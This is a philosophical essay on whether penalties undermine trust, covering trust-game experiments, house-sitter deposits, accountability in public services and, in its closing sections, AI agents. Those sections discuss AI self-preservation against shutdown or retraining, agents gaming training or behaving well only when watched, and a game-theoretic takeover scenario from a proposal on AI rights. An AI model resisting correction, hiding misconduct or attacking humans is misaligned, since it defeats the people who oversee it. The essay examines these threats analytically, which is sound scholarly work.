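Even where the fine did harm, some trustees still acted partly from better motives than fear. A selfish trustee in Bonn would never have returned more than 4 to avoid a fine of 4, but the trustees who met the investor's demand under the threat returned 9.5 on average. Fear of the fine can explain less than half of that. This is evidence against any version of the argument from motive that assumes people under a penalty act only to avoid it.

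It is much harder to tell which better motive the trustees had. A trustee who returns half of what he received may wish the investor well, as Baier's account requires, or he may dislike unequal payoffs. For Jones, it matters whether he returned the money because the investor was counting on him. To test this, experimenters could compare him with someone who received the same money directly from them and could share it with a stranger. If people gave 8 in that case and returned 12 in the trust game, at most 4 of the 12 could be a response to the investor's reliance, and the rest would be ordinary generosity or fairness.

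Hawley's account raises a different problem. In these games, the investor wrote down how much she wanted back, but the trustee never promised to return it. Unless he had some unspoken commitment to share the gains, she couldn't trust him in Hawley's sense, and he broke no commitment by keeping the money. A house-sitter who has given his word and paid a deposit has made a commitment, and a fine might affect him differently from the trustee because it would back up that promise.

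In Bonn, investors who threatened the fine sent 6.8 on average, slightly more than the 6.5 that others sent when no fine was available. The fine could make a selfish trustee return 4 at most, so even with this precaution they were vulnerable to losing money if the trustee turned out to be selfish. If Fehr and Rockenbach are right that investors chose the fine because they wanted cheats to be punished, these investors were also holding the trustee responsible for his choice, as Holton thinks trust requires.

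But even setting generosity aside, an investor could send 6.8 without trusting the trustee. She might enjoy gambling, or she might think he will probably cheat her and look forward to seeing him fined. To find out whether she trusted him, experimenters would have to ask what she expected him to do, and whether she would feel wronged or merely unlucky if he kept the money.

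## Message and legitimacy: what imposing a penalty says

Houser's trustees reacted to a fine in much the same way whether the investor or a draw had imposed it, but they were playing a short game with strangers. A house-sitter who has met the owner, and perhaps likes her, may care a good deal about why she wants his $500. The argument from message concerns what he can conclude from her request:

1. To demand a penalty clause is to express distrust.
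2. Nobody can trust and distrust the same person in the same matter.
3. So demanding a penalty clause ends trust.

Philosophers largely accept the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who also thought that one can neither trust nor distrust someone. An owner who has only just met the sitter may do neither. Her request for a deposit shows that she doesn't yet trust him with the silver, but it can't end trust she never had. The argument matters more for an owner who would otherwise have trusted him.

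"The same matter" can also be narrow. An owner who has seen the sitter drop two glasses may want a deposit against breakages because she doesn't trust him to handle things carefully, but still trust him not to steal.

Another problem with the argument is that people can express attitudes they don't have. An owner who copies a contract from a website without much thought may insult the sitter while trusting him completely. The second premise gives no reason to doubt her trust, because she feels no distrust, but the sitter may feel less goodwill towards her. Whether an owner who asks for a deposit must distrust the sitter is therefore a separate question from how he will respond if he thinks she does.

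### Precaution and distrust

On Hawley's account, you distrust someone when you believe he has a commitment to do something and you don't rely on him to do it. Jason D'Cruz objects with the example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a financier who buys insurance that pays him when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying their loans and isn't relying on them to do so, yet it seems wrong to say he distrusts them. D'Cruz thinks distrust involves withdrawing from reliance on someone because you see him as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity.

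If D'Cruz is right, an owner can ask for a deposit without distrusting the sitter. She may keep her grandmother's silver in the house and want a deposit from anyone who stays there, including people she thinks well of. The deposit expresses distrust only if she wants it because of a fault she sees or suspects in the sitter.

The difference matters to the people affected. A colleague who discovers that you didn't ask for her help because she was busy has nothing to complain about, but if she discovers that you distrusted her for no good reason, she will probably be hurt or angry. The sitter would like to know which case he is in, but he can't tell from the owner's request alone.

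### Four routes to the same deposit

Suppose the sitter pays a $500 deposit in each of four cases. In the first, he is the only sitter the owner has ever asked for one. In the second, an agency requires one from all its sitters. In the third, he offers it without being asked. In the fourth, the owner asks for it but agrees to pay him $500 if she breaks their agreement, for instance by cancelling the day before he is due to arrive. His incentives to look after the furniture are the same in all four cases, but only the first gives him much reason to feel accused.

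A sitter who is asked for a deposit can estimate how likely it is that the owner distrusts him, using the same reasoning that a trustor uses to judge a trustee. Suppose that 20 in every 100 owners distrust a sitter like him. If owners are free to choose, perhaps 18 of those 20 ask for a deposit, and only 8 of the other 80 do. The probability that an owner who asks distrusts him is then 18/26, or 0.69. If deposits are common, and 40 of the other 80 ask for one as well as the same 18, the probability is 18/58, or 0.31. If an agency requires a deposit from every sitter, the probability stays at 0.20, because he learns nothing about the owner's trust from the request.

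Now suppose the agency lets owners cross out the clause, and 32 of the 80 do so, but only 1 of the 20 who distrust him does.

| How the deposit came about | Probability that the owner distrusts him |
|---|---|
| Owners choose, and few ask unless they distrust the sitter | 0.69 |
| Owners choose, and half of those who don't distrust him ask | 0.31 |
| The agency requires it without exception | 0.20 |
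| The agency allows a waiver, and the owner keeps the clause | 0.28 |
| The agency allows a waiver, and the owner crosses it out | 0.03 |

Once owners can waive the clause, keeping it becomes a mild sign of distrust, even though the owner has only left a standard form unchanged. The option to waive may help owners who want to show trust, as Fehr and List suggested, but it is a disadvantage for those who would rather not reveal anything.

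A general rule spares the sitter an insult only if it doesn't single out a group as suspect. If the agency requires deposits only from sitters under 25, or only from foreigners, each of them can see that it suspects people like him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negative stereotypes, which portray whole groups as untrustworthy, often influence distrust. Removing the insult also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since lateness increased when the nurseries fined all late parents alike.

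### Who proposes it and whom it binds

When the sitter offers a deposit, he can't take it as an accusation, because the owner hasn't asked for one. She may even refuse it and say she doesn't need it. But offers are sometimes less voluntary than they look. If everyone in town knows that this owner turns away sitters who don't mention a deposit, his offer is a response to her unspoken demand.

For the same reason, consent doesn't settle whether the terms are insulting. A sitter who needs somewhere to live for the month may agree to a deposit, a camera in the kitchen and a nightly inspection by the neighbour. He can't then complain that the owner tricked him, but he can still think the terms are insulting, since people accept insulting terms when they have no better choice. His consent matters more when he could easily have refused and had some say in the terms.

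A deposit also lets the owner cheat the sitter. Once she holds his $500, she could claim a vase is missing and keep the money, and he would have trouble proving there never was a vase. If she imposes this risk on him and accepts no penalty herself, she treats her own honesty as beyond question and his as doubtful. A matching penalty for her would correct that, as would leaving the money with someone they both know, who would decide any dispute.

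The two penalties needn't be equal in dollars, since $500 may be a month's food for a student and very little for someone rich. Binding both sides removes the suggestion that one needs more control than the other. But even a perfectly balanced arrangement can express distrust in both directions, as when two enemies exchange prisoners, and two friends might still be sorry that either of them had proposed it.

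### How large it is and why

If the owner would keep the whole $500 when the sitter chips a $3 mug, he may suspect that she wants the money or enjoys having power over him. Charging him the cost of whatever he damages, up to $500, would protect her just as well. Fehr and Rockenbach's finding that threats backfired mainly when investors demanded more than a fair share suggests that people notice such motives. A penalty can also be too small. If the owner charges $20 for failing to feed the cat, the sitter might infer that she doesn't much mind if he misses a feeding, and go away for the weekend.

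The reason given for a sanction can change its message even if the terms stay the same. An owner who asks a sitter for a deposit could say that her last tenant's dog ate the sofa, that her insurer insists on it, or that she has found people need something to keep them honest. The sitter will probably like the third explanation least, because it implies that he might be dishonest without a deposit. Experiments reported by Marlon Mooijman and colleagues in *On Sanction-Goal Justifications* (2017) support this. People followed rules less when an authority said it punished breaches to deter them than when it said offenders deserved punishment or gave no reason. People who heard the deterrent reason felt distrusted, which helped to explain the difference.

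This is awkward for anyone who designs penalties, because the true reason for them is very often deterrence. An authority that used penalties to deter people but said only that offenders deserved them would be hiding its purpose, and people who found out could reasonably trust it less. An owner can avoid the problem more honestly by saying that she can't tell strangers apart and asks everyone for the same amount, which is also true.

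Timing probably matters too. In *The Detrimental Effects of No Trust*, Schutter, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) studied people whom another player had declined to trust. Every participant was the second player in a modified trust game, and the first player, whose decisions the researchers had programmed, always chose to divide the money himself. For half of the participants, the first player started with the chips and kept them. For the other half, the participant started with the chips and the first player took them away. The final payoffs were the same.

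In the first experiment, with 124 students, those who had lost the chips blamed the other player more (4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2) and were somewhat more inclined to think he had acted from a lack of trust. In the second, 140 students then each received 75 new chips to divide with someone else. Those from whom the first player had taken control gave away 32 on average, compared with 36 for the others. The reduction was about the same whether the recipient was the player who hadn't trusted them or an uninvolved third person.

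If penalties work in the same way, a sitter who has had the keys for two summers without a deposit will mind being asked for one in the third more than a new sitter would. But Schutter and colleagues tested refusals to trust, not penalties, and they describe the effect on giving as small. In the second experiment, participants who had lost control were no more likely than the others to attribute the decision to low trust, so they may have been reacting to having something taken from them.

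### Being asked to explain

An owner could also ask the sitter to account for what happens in her house. He would write her a note about anything he broke and tell her why he had called one plumber instead of another. This gives him a reason to be careful, because some conduct is embarrassing to explain, but it also lets him show when damage was accidental.

In a trust game at the University of Turku, 216 people played in changing groups of three, with two senders and one responder. Each sender started with 12 points. In some groups, the senders could pay to reduce the responder's earnings after seeing how much was returned. In others, the responder had to write them a justification. Other groups had both arrangements or neither. Senders gave an average of 5.7 points with neither arrangement, 6.2 with punishment, 6.9 with justification and 7.3 with both. The amounts returned rose in the same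 order, from 8.0 points per sender to 11.7.

These differences are suggestive at best. In the first round, the duty to justify had a nearly significant effect on both senders and responders, while the power to punish didn't. Over all six rounds, neither effect was significant. The written justifications are more revealing. Some responders who faced no punishment wrote that they wanted the money, but none of those who could be punished did. Senders spent about 7 points punishing a responder who left the space blank, and about 1 point punishing one who appealed to reciprocity.

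So the two methods can work together, and people may accept a penalty for refusing to explain themselves more readily than a penalty for every loss. An owner who keeps the deposit only if the sitter can't say what happened to the vase allows that the sitter may have a good explanation.

### Blame as a sanction

Suppose there was no deposit, and the sitter has sold the silver. The owner reproaches him, meaning to hurt him, and he finds it painful. Her reproach is an informal sanction, and she seems entitled to it precisely because she trusted him. On Holton's account, she has been ready to feel betrayed since she gave him the keys.

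Trust seems to license some sanctions without requiring anyone to use them. An owner who feels betrayed by her sitter doesn't penalise him if she keeps the feeling to herself. But if she has a right to feel betrayed, she plausibly also has a right to say so, since it would be strange to admit that he had wronged her and deny that she could reproach him for it. She doesn't have to be ready to use that right in order to trust him. A very forgiving owner could trust people and never say a harsh word to those who let her down.

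This refutes the claim that sanctions as such have no place in trust. It doesn't show that deposits fit with trust as well as blame does, because the two usually have different meanings. When the owner reproaches the sitter, she reveals that she expected better of him. If she had shrugged and said she saw it coming, he would have learned that she never trusted him much. Blame also depends on fault. Karen Jones points out that it is wrong to feel betrayed when someone fails by accident. An owner, however, may keep a deposit after a burglary if the contract allows it.

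Blame loses this meaning when someone threatens it in advance. If the owner hands over the keys and warns the sitter that she will tell the whole street about anything that goes missing, she turns her future reproach into a conditional penalty. He will wonder why she mentioned it, as he would if she asked for a deposit.

### Law and a culture of trust

Simpson (2024) argues in *Trust and the Rule of Law* that disapproval is enough to stop people picking their noses in public, but that more demanding norms need material penalties. He says people enforce the norm of trustworthiness, which requires them to fulfil their commitments, with disapproval, material penalties or both, depending on the context. Those who enforce it typically think this is fair, because someone who breaks his word while benefiting from other people's honesty is free-riding.

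Simpson describes a culture of trust as one in which people can reasonably assume, without special evidence, that others will keep their commitments. Most people in such a culture do keep them, and social norms help ensure that they do. Being able to pick out the few honest people in a dishonest town wouldn't be enough. Penalties therefore support the assumption that lets someone trust a stranger.

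He then argues that such a culture and the rule of law support each other. The law makes trust less risky by limiting how badly a dealing can go wrong. It also extends cooperation beyond the family or tribe, because strangers from different groups who obey the same laws have some reason to expect that they share other rules. Legal rules also resemble norms of trustworthiness in structure. Both take priority over people's other aims and apply to everyone, and people impose them on those who resist. Many people also come to accept them as standards for their own conduct.

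This generality explains why the sitter doesn't resent the law against theft, which binds the owner, the judge and the neighbours as much as him. Punishing people under a general rule also sends a message to those who would keep faith anyway. Simpson cites Samuel Bowles's survey of experiments, in which a third to two thirds of people cooperate as long as others do. If they see cheats go unpunished, they may conclude that they are being taken for fools and stop cooperating. Punishing a cheat can reassure them and so support trust among people who are never punished themselves.

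To show that the law needs trust in return, Simpson imagines a population of egoists governed by conscientious officials. Nobody would think less of a thief. Even his victim would deal with him again if a contract gave them both the right incentives, with no need for apology or forgiveness. Nor would anyone bother to report a crime against someone else or appear as a witness. The officials would have to make up for this with intensive surveillance and severe punishments. Real legal systems need less surveillance and less severe punishments because ordinary citizens blame offenders and help to catch them.

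This is a good reply to Williamson, who thought contracts and institutions replace trust outside close relationships, but one step is weaker. Simpson says effective enforcement leads some people to follow rules without working out each time whether they benefit, and that they then do so as robustly as people with a moral commitment. But someone who stopped calculating because crime was never worthwhile might well start again if the police went on strike, as Pettit's idea of standby motives suggests. Simpson's own definition of trustworthiness gives commitments priority over self-interest, and this person gives them priority only while it is convenient. He also says his argument is about how people have reason to think and isn't an empirical claim, although he mentions studies in which trust and obedience to law go together.

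### Penalties for missing targets

Public services are a harder test, because their penalties are often general and published in advance, yet professionals may still resent them. In her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised how Britain had come to hold teachers, doctors, police officers and academics to account. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she describes how regulators rank schools, hospitals and universities in league tables of performance indicators, and how their funding depends on the results. A university department with a low research rating may lose its funding and close.

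She thinks these arrangements often damage the work they are supposed to improve. Regulators choose indicators that are easy to measure. If one examination board sets easier papers, a school has a reason to use it even if the syllabus is worse, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on quick procedures. Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of operating time and must take 50 patients off its list or lose funding. Minor operations take an hour each and major ones take five. The hospital misses the target and loses funding if it treats the 20 sickest patients, but meets the target easily if it treats 100 people with minor complaints.

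The surgeons in the first hospital were penalised for doing what patients trust surgeons to do. In the terms used for the house-sitter, the penalty doesn't fit the breach, because there was no breach. Applying the penalty to every hospital in the country only spreads the mismatch. Some targets also conflict. O'Neill gives the example of universities that must admit half of each age group and maintain their standards. People who have to meet such demands may conclude that those who set them neither understand the work nor trust the people who do it.

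Her evidence that accountability breeds mistrust is less convincing. She says that public trust should be recovering if the new controls worked, but that reports of mistrust are growing instead. Earlier in the same lectures, though, she argues that opinion polls are poor evidence about trust, since people who tell pollsters that they distrust doctors still want their operations. If so, the polls can't show that accountability has failed to restore trust. Even if trust did fall, the fall might have come first and led governments to introduce the controls.

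There is also a good case for holding professionals to account. A former inspector, writing for BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), rejected O'Neill's diagnosis and defended the culture of accountability. One speaker at a 2008 panel discussion, published as the British Academy's *Trust in Public Life*, argued that moderate suspicion is healthy when dealing with power. Patients can rarely judge a doctor's work, and many parents have only one school within reach, so they can't protect themselves by going elsewhere. O'Neill values professional discretion, but Baier thought this discretion was what made trust dangerous. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor whom O'Neill mentions, murdered many patients who trusted him. Closer scrutiny of his records might have saved some of them.

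O'Neill doesn't want to abolish accountability. She later told Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill* that the accountability regimes of the previous forty years had not always been built "very intelligently", and Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* presents her as calling for better ones. One improvement would be to penalise professionals for doing what they were trusted not to do, such as falsifying records or neglecting a patient, and to treat a missed target as a reason to ask questions. A hospital that had treated the 20 sickest patients could then explain why it missed its target. This would take more work than reading a league table. Inspectors would need enough judgement to tell a good explanation from an excuse, and the public would have to trust that judgement.

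### Contracts of employment and marriage

An ordinary employment contract is fairly unobjectionable by these standards. The employer may dismiss a cashier who steals, and the cashier may leave or sue if the employer doesn't pay her. The same terms apply to every cashier, and one who is late for the first time usually gets a warning. A new cashier has no reason to think her manager suspects her. Now suppose he asks only her to agree to lose a week's wages whenever the till is short. The clause singles her out, places no matching obligation on him, and punishes her for other people's mistakes as well as her own. She may sign it because she needs the job, but she would be right to conclude that he doesn't trust her with the till.

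Marriage is a harder case. Couples who marry accept laws about property and divorce, and few of them feel insulted. A widow who asks her second husband to agree that her house will go to her children isn't accusing him of anything either, and the agreement isn't a sanction, because he loses nothing if he breaches it. But suppose she asks him to agree to pay her $50,000 if he is ever unfaithful. He might be dismayed even if she makes the clause mutual, chooses a sum that suits their incomes and explains that all her friends have one. He had thought she trusted him to be faithful because he loves her, and the clause gives him the wrong kind of reason.

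A penalty clause might mean something different to a couple like Gordon's Alice and Sam, who are trying to recover from an affair. If Sam proposed the clause himself, Alice could take it as a sign that he was serious. She already knows that he can betray her, so the penalty reveals no new suspicion, and they might agree to cancel the clause after a few years.

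## Machine agents: what it means to trust or penalise them

Sam can offer Alice a penalty clause because he has money he would mind losing. It is less clear what an artificial agent could offer. Suppose the owner gives up on house-sitters and uses an AI agent instead, a program that runs on a company's computers and can take actions as well as answer questions. While she is abroad, it controls her locks and heating, checks her email for bills, and can spend up to $2,000 of her money on repairs. If a pipe bursts, it decides whom to call, so it has the kind of discretion that Baier thought made trust dangerous.

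The owner might wonder whether she can trust the agent or only rely on it, and whether anyone could penalise it. These questions can have different answers. A program that does whatever earns it the most money might respond to fines exactly as an economist would predict, but Baier would say nobody could trust it. A program that reads medical scans might deserve trust on some accounts even though no penalty could influence it.

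### The view that machines allow only reliance

Philosophers of trust have often used machines as their standard example of something we can rely on but not trust. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes two of them. Holton says that a machine can disappoint us but not betray us. Jones calls her old car "reliable rather than trustworthy", because we can trust only "things that have wills". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some philosophers regard trust in artefacts as a category mistake. It also raises the practical worry that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and so misunderstand what it can do.

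An AI agent is harder to classify than an old car because it responds to what people tell it. If the owner writes that she no longer cares about the orchid and is counting on the agent to close the skylight before a storm, it will probably do so. The sitter who thought only of his deposit kept watering the orchid, so on Jones's account the agent may look more trustworthy than he did. A defender of the reliance-only view can reply that the agent merely received a new instruction, and would have closed the skylight just as readily if the owner had said she was curious to see it shut.

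The owner could test this by giving the agent two jobs and time for only one, and mentioning that she is depending on one of them. If the agent regularly chose that one, her dependence would be influencing its choice. Philosophers could still disagree about whether this amounts to treating her dependence as a reason, or whether that requires a will of the kind Jones has in mind.

Nickel thinks the reliance-only view overlooks how people react when machines fail. People can get angry at a car that won't start or a computer that won't print the last chapter of a dissertation. If they had only predicted that the machine would probably work, its failure should puzzle them rather than anger them. He infers that they also felt entitled to have the machine work, because that is its purpose. A gambler who bets on heads has no such complaint against a coin that lands tails, but he might reasonably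 be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't accept. On Nickel's account, we trust an artefact when we are willing to rely on it for something we value, judge that doing so is worthwhile, and believe we are entitled to have it perform.

Anger is rather weak evidence for this, since people also get angry at rain on a wedding day without thinking the weather was supposed to be fine. Nickel claims only that the feeling of entitlement exists, not that it is ultimately legitimate. But his account does explain why a broken lock is a failure in a way that rain isn't.

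Nickel also points out that trust is hard to identify when people can't avoid a technology. A study of electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates took the fact that nobody requested a recount as a sign that voters trusted the system. But the rulers' courts had appointed the voters, and citizens had no other system to choose. Nickel thinks it is better to ask whether people would rely on the technology if they had a real alternative. An employee whose firm requires her to use an AI agent may therefore rely on it without trusting it.

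### Trust in makers and operators

Perhaps someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. This proposal lets us keep the word "trust" for people and still make sense of ordinary talk about trusting machines. Nickel objects that it misidentifies what we rely on. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee makes it fire on that occasion. He thinks we can trust something to do a job only if we could rely on that same thing to do it, so if he trusts anything to start the car, it must be the car.

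The owner can trust the company to test its agent and keep her email private, because its employees do those things. But if the agent calls an electrician when it should have called a plumber, no employee made that decision, and perhaps none could have predicted it. Trust in the company therefore covers less of the agent's conduct as the agent makes more decisions on its own.

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, proposes that we should trust the whole network around an AI system if its technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that saying a network betrayed us sounds as odd as saying a program did. They also object that a network can treat some group unjustly even when everybody in it means well and every machine works, in which case we shouldn't trust it. The second objection seems stronger because it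 gives the owner a reason to examine both the people who run the network and how it works as a whole.

### Functions and contracts

If a machine could be trustworthy without a will, there would be less need to look for people behind it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness in a given matter as a disposition to meet one's obligations in it. How strong the disposition must be depends on the context. A machine's obligations come from its functions. Its design function is what its makers intended it to do. It can also have an etiological function, which is something useful that things of its kind have done in the past and that helps explain why people still make them.

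The two functions can conflict. Suppose a cancer-diagnosis program's design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as its makers planned, but people keep making cancer-diagnosis programs because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design when the two conflict, so the program isn't trustworthy. They think Hawley's account has trouble here, because if a machine's commitments come from its design, this program has kept all of them. They also imagine a self-driving car that never takes on a commitment to drive anyone anywhere. It would be strange to call this car trustworthy, even though Hawley thinks one way to be trustworthy is to avoid commitments one might break.

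J. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommender system would seem to be trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account even if it spread conspiracy theories, because its function is to keep people watching and it might do that extremely well. They reply that it is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. This is easier to accept if trust has three parts, because a viewer can trust the system to find him something entertaining without trusting it to inform him. But their reply also means that a machine can be trustworthy in doing something its users would be better off without.

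Kelp and Simion also say that an AI system can betray us. They borrow an example from Hawley about a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you can't feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he has no duty to bring them. If betrayal requires only falling short of what we were entitled to expect, a machine that fails in its function can betray us too. Many people would still say that a hospital betrayed its patients by using the faulty cancer program, and that the program merely failed.

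Because this account doesn't require any particular motive, it seems to leave room for penalties. Suppose an agent keeps out of the owner's private email only while the company checks on it and can punish it. Simion and Kelp ask how a machine functions in normal conditions, so this agent seems to be trustworthy only if those conditions include checks and punishments. The owner would want to know whether they do, but the account doesn't specify this.

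Computer scientists have developed an account that resembles Hawley's. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) holds that a person trusts an AI model to keep a particular contract if she believes the model can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. If she sees no risk, she isn't trusting it. A "contract" is any function people expect the model to perform, such as being accurate or treating races equally, and the model needn't have agreed to it. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

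People can trust a model to keep a narrow contract even when its overall record is poor. Suppose half the faults in the owner's house are leaks and half are electrical, and the agent chooses the right tradesman for 90 per cent of leaks and 10 per cent of electrical faults. It is right only half the time overall, but an owner who knows this pattern can reasonably trust it to choose a tradesman for leaks.

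Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, a researcher could measure how much people trust a model, secretly make the model worse, and measure again. If their trust doesn't fall, something else was causing it, such as an attractive interface. This matters because some researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean a property of the system and others use it to mean how users see the system, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. A company could improve how users see its agent by giving it a friendlier voice.

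Jacovi and colleagues count something as AI only if the user attributes intentions to it, and say that trust in other automation can be considered reliance. This is hard to accept, because if the owner thinks her agent has intentions and her neighbour thinks it is an elaborate timer, she can trust it while he only relies on it. That may describe their attitudes correctly, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about the agent.

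### Whose interest is it?

On Hardin's account, the agent would have to take the owner's interests into account because they are hers. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Hardin putting this from the truster's point of view: "because they are mine". The agent wouldn't need to feel any warmth towards her, but it would need interests of its own, including an interest in continuing to deal with her.

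Many AI systems start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't be motivated by the prospect of work next summer. The company could give the agent a memory and instruct it to keep this customer. The agent would then adjust to her wishes much as an ambitious sitter would. But if the company decided next month that small houses weren't worth the trouble, it could change the instruction, and the agent's apparent interest in her would end. She therefore needs to know whether the company wants to keep her.

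It probably does, to some extent. If she pays $20 a month, she is worth $240 a year to the company, which gives it little reason to protect her $5,000 painting. If news of a theft would drive away a thousand customers like her, the company would lose $240,000 a year, which is a much better reason. Like the baker who wants his customers to come back, it will protect people's interests when neglecting them would make people leave. But a company can also keep customers by giving them things that are bad for them, as the recommender system shows.

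Nickel uses Hardin's idea to argue that sanctions on designers are a sound basis for trust. If a user has evidence that a failure would bring the designer punishment, a damaged reputation or lost business, she can see why the designer has a strong interest in serving her. Evidence that independent parties who share her values have staked their reputations on the product also helps. She can understand both kinds of evidence without calculating probabilities.

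He thinks such evidence also makes trust more stable. Suppose someone joins a social networking site because her friends have had no trouble with it. One friend then finds that her private details are public and blames the software, though the mistake was her own. The newcomer may give up on the site at once. If she knew that an independent body checked its privacy standards, she might hesitate. In this example, supervision supports her trust in the site, and it is hard to see why anyone would find it insulting.

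### What a deterrent sanction requires

Whether the agent itself could be penalised is a separate matter. For a threatened sanction to deter an agent, four conditions have to hold:

1. The agent has something it would rather keep.
2. It can foresee that a breach may cost it that thing.
3. It will still exist, as the same agent, when the penalty falls.
4. There is a real chance that someone will detect the breach.

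None of these conditions refers to feelings. Here, an agent would rather keep something if it will give up other things to avoid losing it. A sitter with a $500 deposit usually meets all four conditions. A smoke alarm meets none of the first three, so threatening to throw it away could not deter it from going off at night.

The threat of shutdown can deter an AI agent even if it doesn't fear death, because an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would stop it achieving the goal. But software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, and an agent that expects to be replaced in March whatever it does has little to lose by misbehaving in February. The threat is also weak if a thousand copies of the agent are working towards the same goal and it makes no difference to them which copy achieves it, since shutting one down reduces their capacity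 by only a thousandth. The company would have to threaten to shut them all down. Among people this would be an unjust collective punishment, but it may be the only penalty that would deter such copies.

Retraining is a stranger penalty because it leaves the agent running but with different aims, and afterwards the agent may not count the change as a loss. The threat can deter only an agent that already gives weight to what its later version will pursue. Some systems may do this, since AI models in some tests have resisted attempts to change their goals. But such an agent can avoid retraining either by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct.

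The owner could also cut off the agent's access to her bank account. This protects her, as taking back a sitter's keys would, even if the agent has no preference about it. It deters the agent only if the agent would rather keep the access, perhaps because it needs to make payments to finish its work.

An agent can forfeit a deposit only if it can own something. Under present law AI systems are themselves property, so if the owner of the locks demanded a $500 deposit before handing over control of them, the company would pay the deposit and bear its loss. The company might give the agent a budget and deduct the $500 from that. The deduction would then matter to the agent to the extent that a larger budget helped it achieve its goal.

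The company may find it easier to detect breaches by an agent than by a person, because it can record every action the agent takes. The records help only if someone reads them and can tell a breach from a reasonable decision. If the agent had a slow leak repaired three days late, its log would show the delay, but not necessarily whether the delay was sensible.

### Penalties during training

Developers already use something they call a penalty. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses, a rule scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to make low-scoring responses less likely. If the company gives its house agent a low score whenever it opens email unrelated to bills, then after enough rounds the agent will seldom open such email.

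A training penalty differs from a sanction because it works even if the agent neither wants nor foresees a high score. It changes the agent's dispositions, whereas a sanction leaves them as they are and gives the agent a reason to act differently. If training has worked, the agent will leave the private email alone even when no further scores are coming, but an agent that held back only because of a threatened fine will open it once the threat ends.

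Punishment often both deters people and changes their character. A child who loses her pocket money for lying has a reason not to lie next week, and may also grow into someone who doesn't lie. These effects can be separated more cleanly in machines, and all four arguments against sanctions are weak when applied to penalties confined to training. An agent whose training is over can't be acting from fear of such a penalty. Its good conduct is evidence of its dispositions, because no threat explains it. The owner hasn't insulted it, since she had no part in its training. She is still vulnerable to the agent because its training may have failed.

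The distinction can fail in two ways. Training might teach the agent to avoid private email only when someone is likely to check, because it received low scores only on those occasions. It would then behave like a sitter who is honest only when watched, although nobody had threatened it. Alternatively, an agent that already has goals and understands that it is in training could give high-scoring responses to keep the algorithm from changing those goals. Training works as a sanction for that agent, and the developer can learn very little from its good scores.

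### Giving an AI system something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed a way to meet the condition that an agent must have something it would rather keep. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. The proposal covers future systems that plan over long periods, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and are roughly as capable as people. Such systems needn't be conscious, and Salib and Goldstein point out that companies already have these rights.

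The argument starts from a simple game in which humans and an AI can each ignore or attack the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

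Only the order of the payoffs matters. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

A law that punished AI systems for attacking wouldn't change this. The AI expects humans to attack it anyway, so it would get 0 if it behaved well. To make good behaviour the better choice, the punishment would have to reduce the 1,000 it gets from attacking to less than 0. But the AI has no property to forfeit, and its company was already going to switch it off or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that further sanctions would add little deterrence.

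They also argue that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not make humans safer. It would help the AI only at humans' expense, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it, and the AI would know this. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

Small contracts avoid these problems. Humans might supply computing power for the AI to use for its own purposes, in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides gain from each exchange and can expect to gain from the next, so each has a growing reason not to destroy the other. Hume's neighbours reason the same way about their corn. An AI that kept its contracts so that it could keep trading would nearly meet Hardin's definition of a trustworthy partner.

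Suppose an attack by an AI has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and success would be worth 5,000 to the AI while failure would leave it with nothing. The attack is worth 500 on average, which is more than the 0 the AI expects if humans are going to shut it down regardless, but less than the 800 it would get from peaceful trade. Ordinary penalties can also work once an AI has property, because it can be fined. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could recognise an AI's contracts and property only as long as the AI didn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

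### Objections to the proposal

The most serious worry is that rights would make AI systems more powerful. If the AI in the example spent its earnings on computers and doubled its chance of winning, an attack would be worth 1,000, more than the 800 it gets from trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI would attack only if it gained more by winning than by continuing to trade, and trade can grow too. If trade were worth 1,200 by then, the AI would still keep the peace. They think the conditions for cooperation are surprisingly durable, but nothing in the example guarantees that trade will grow as quickly as power. Partly because of this risk, they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private.

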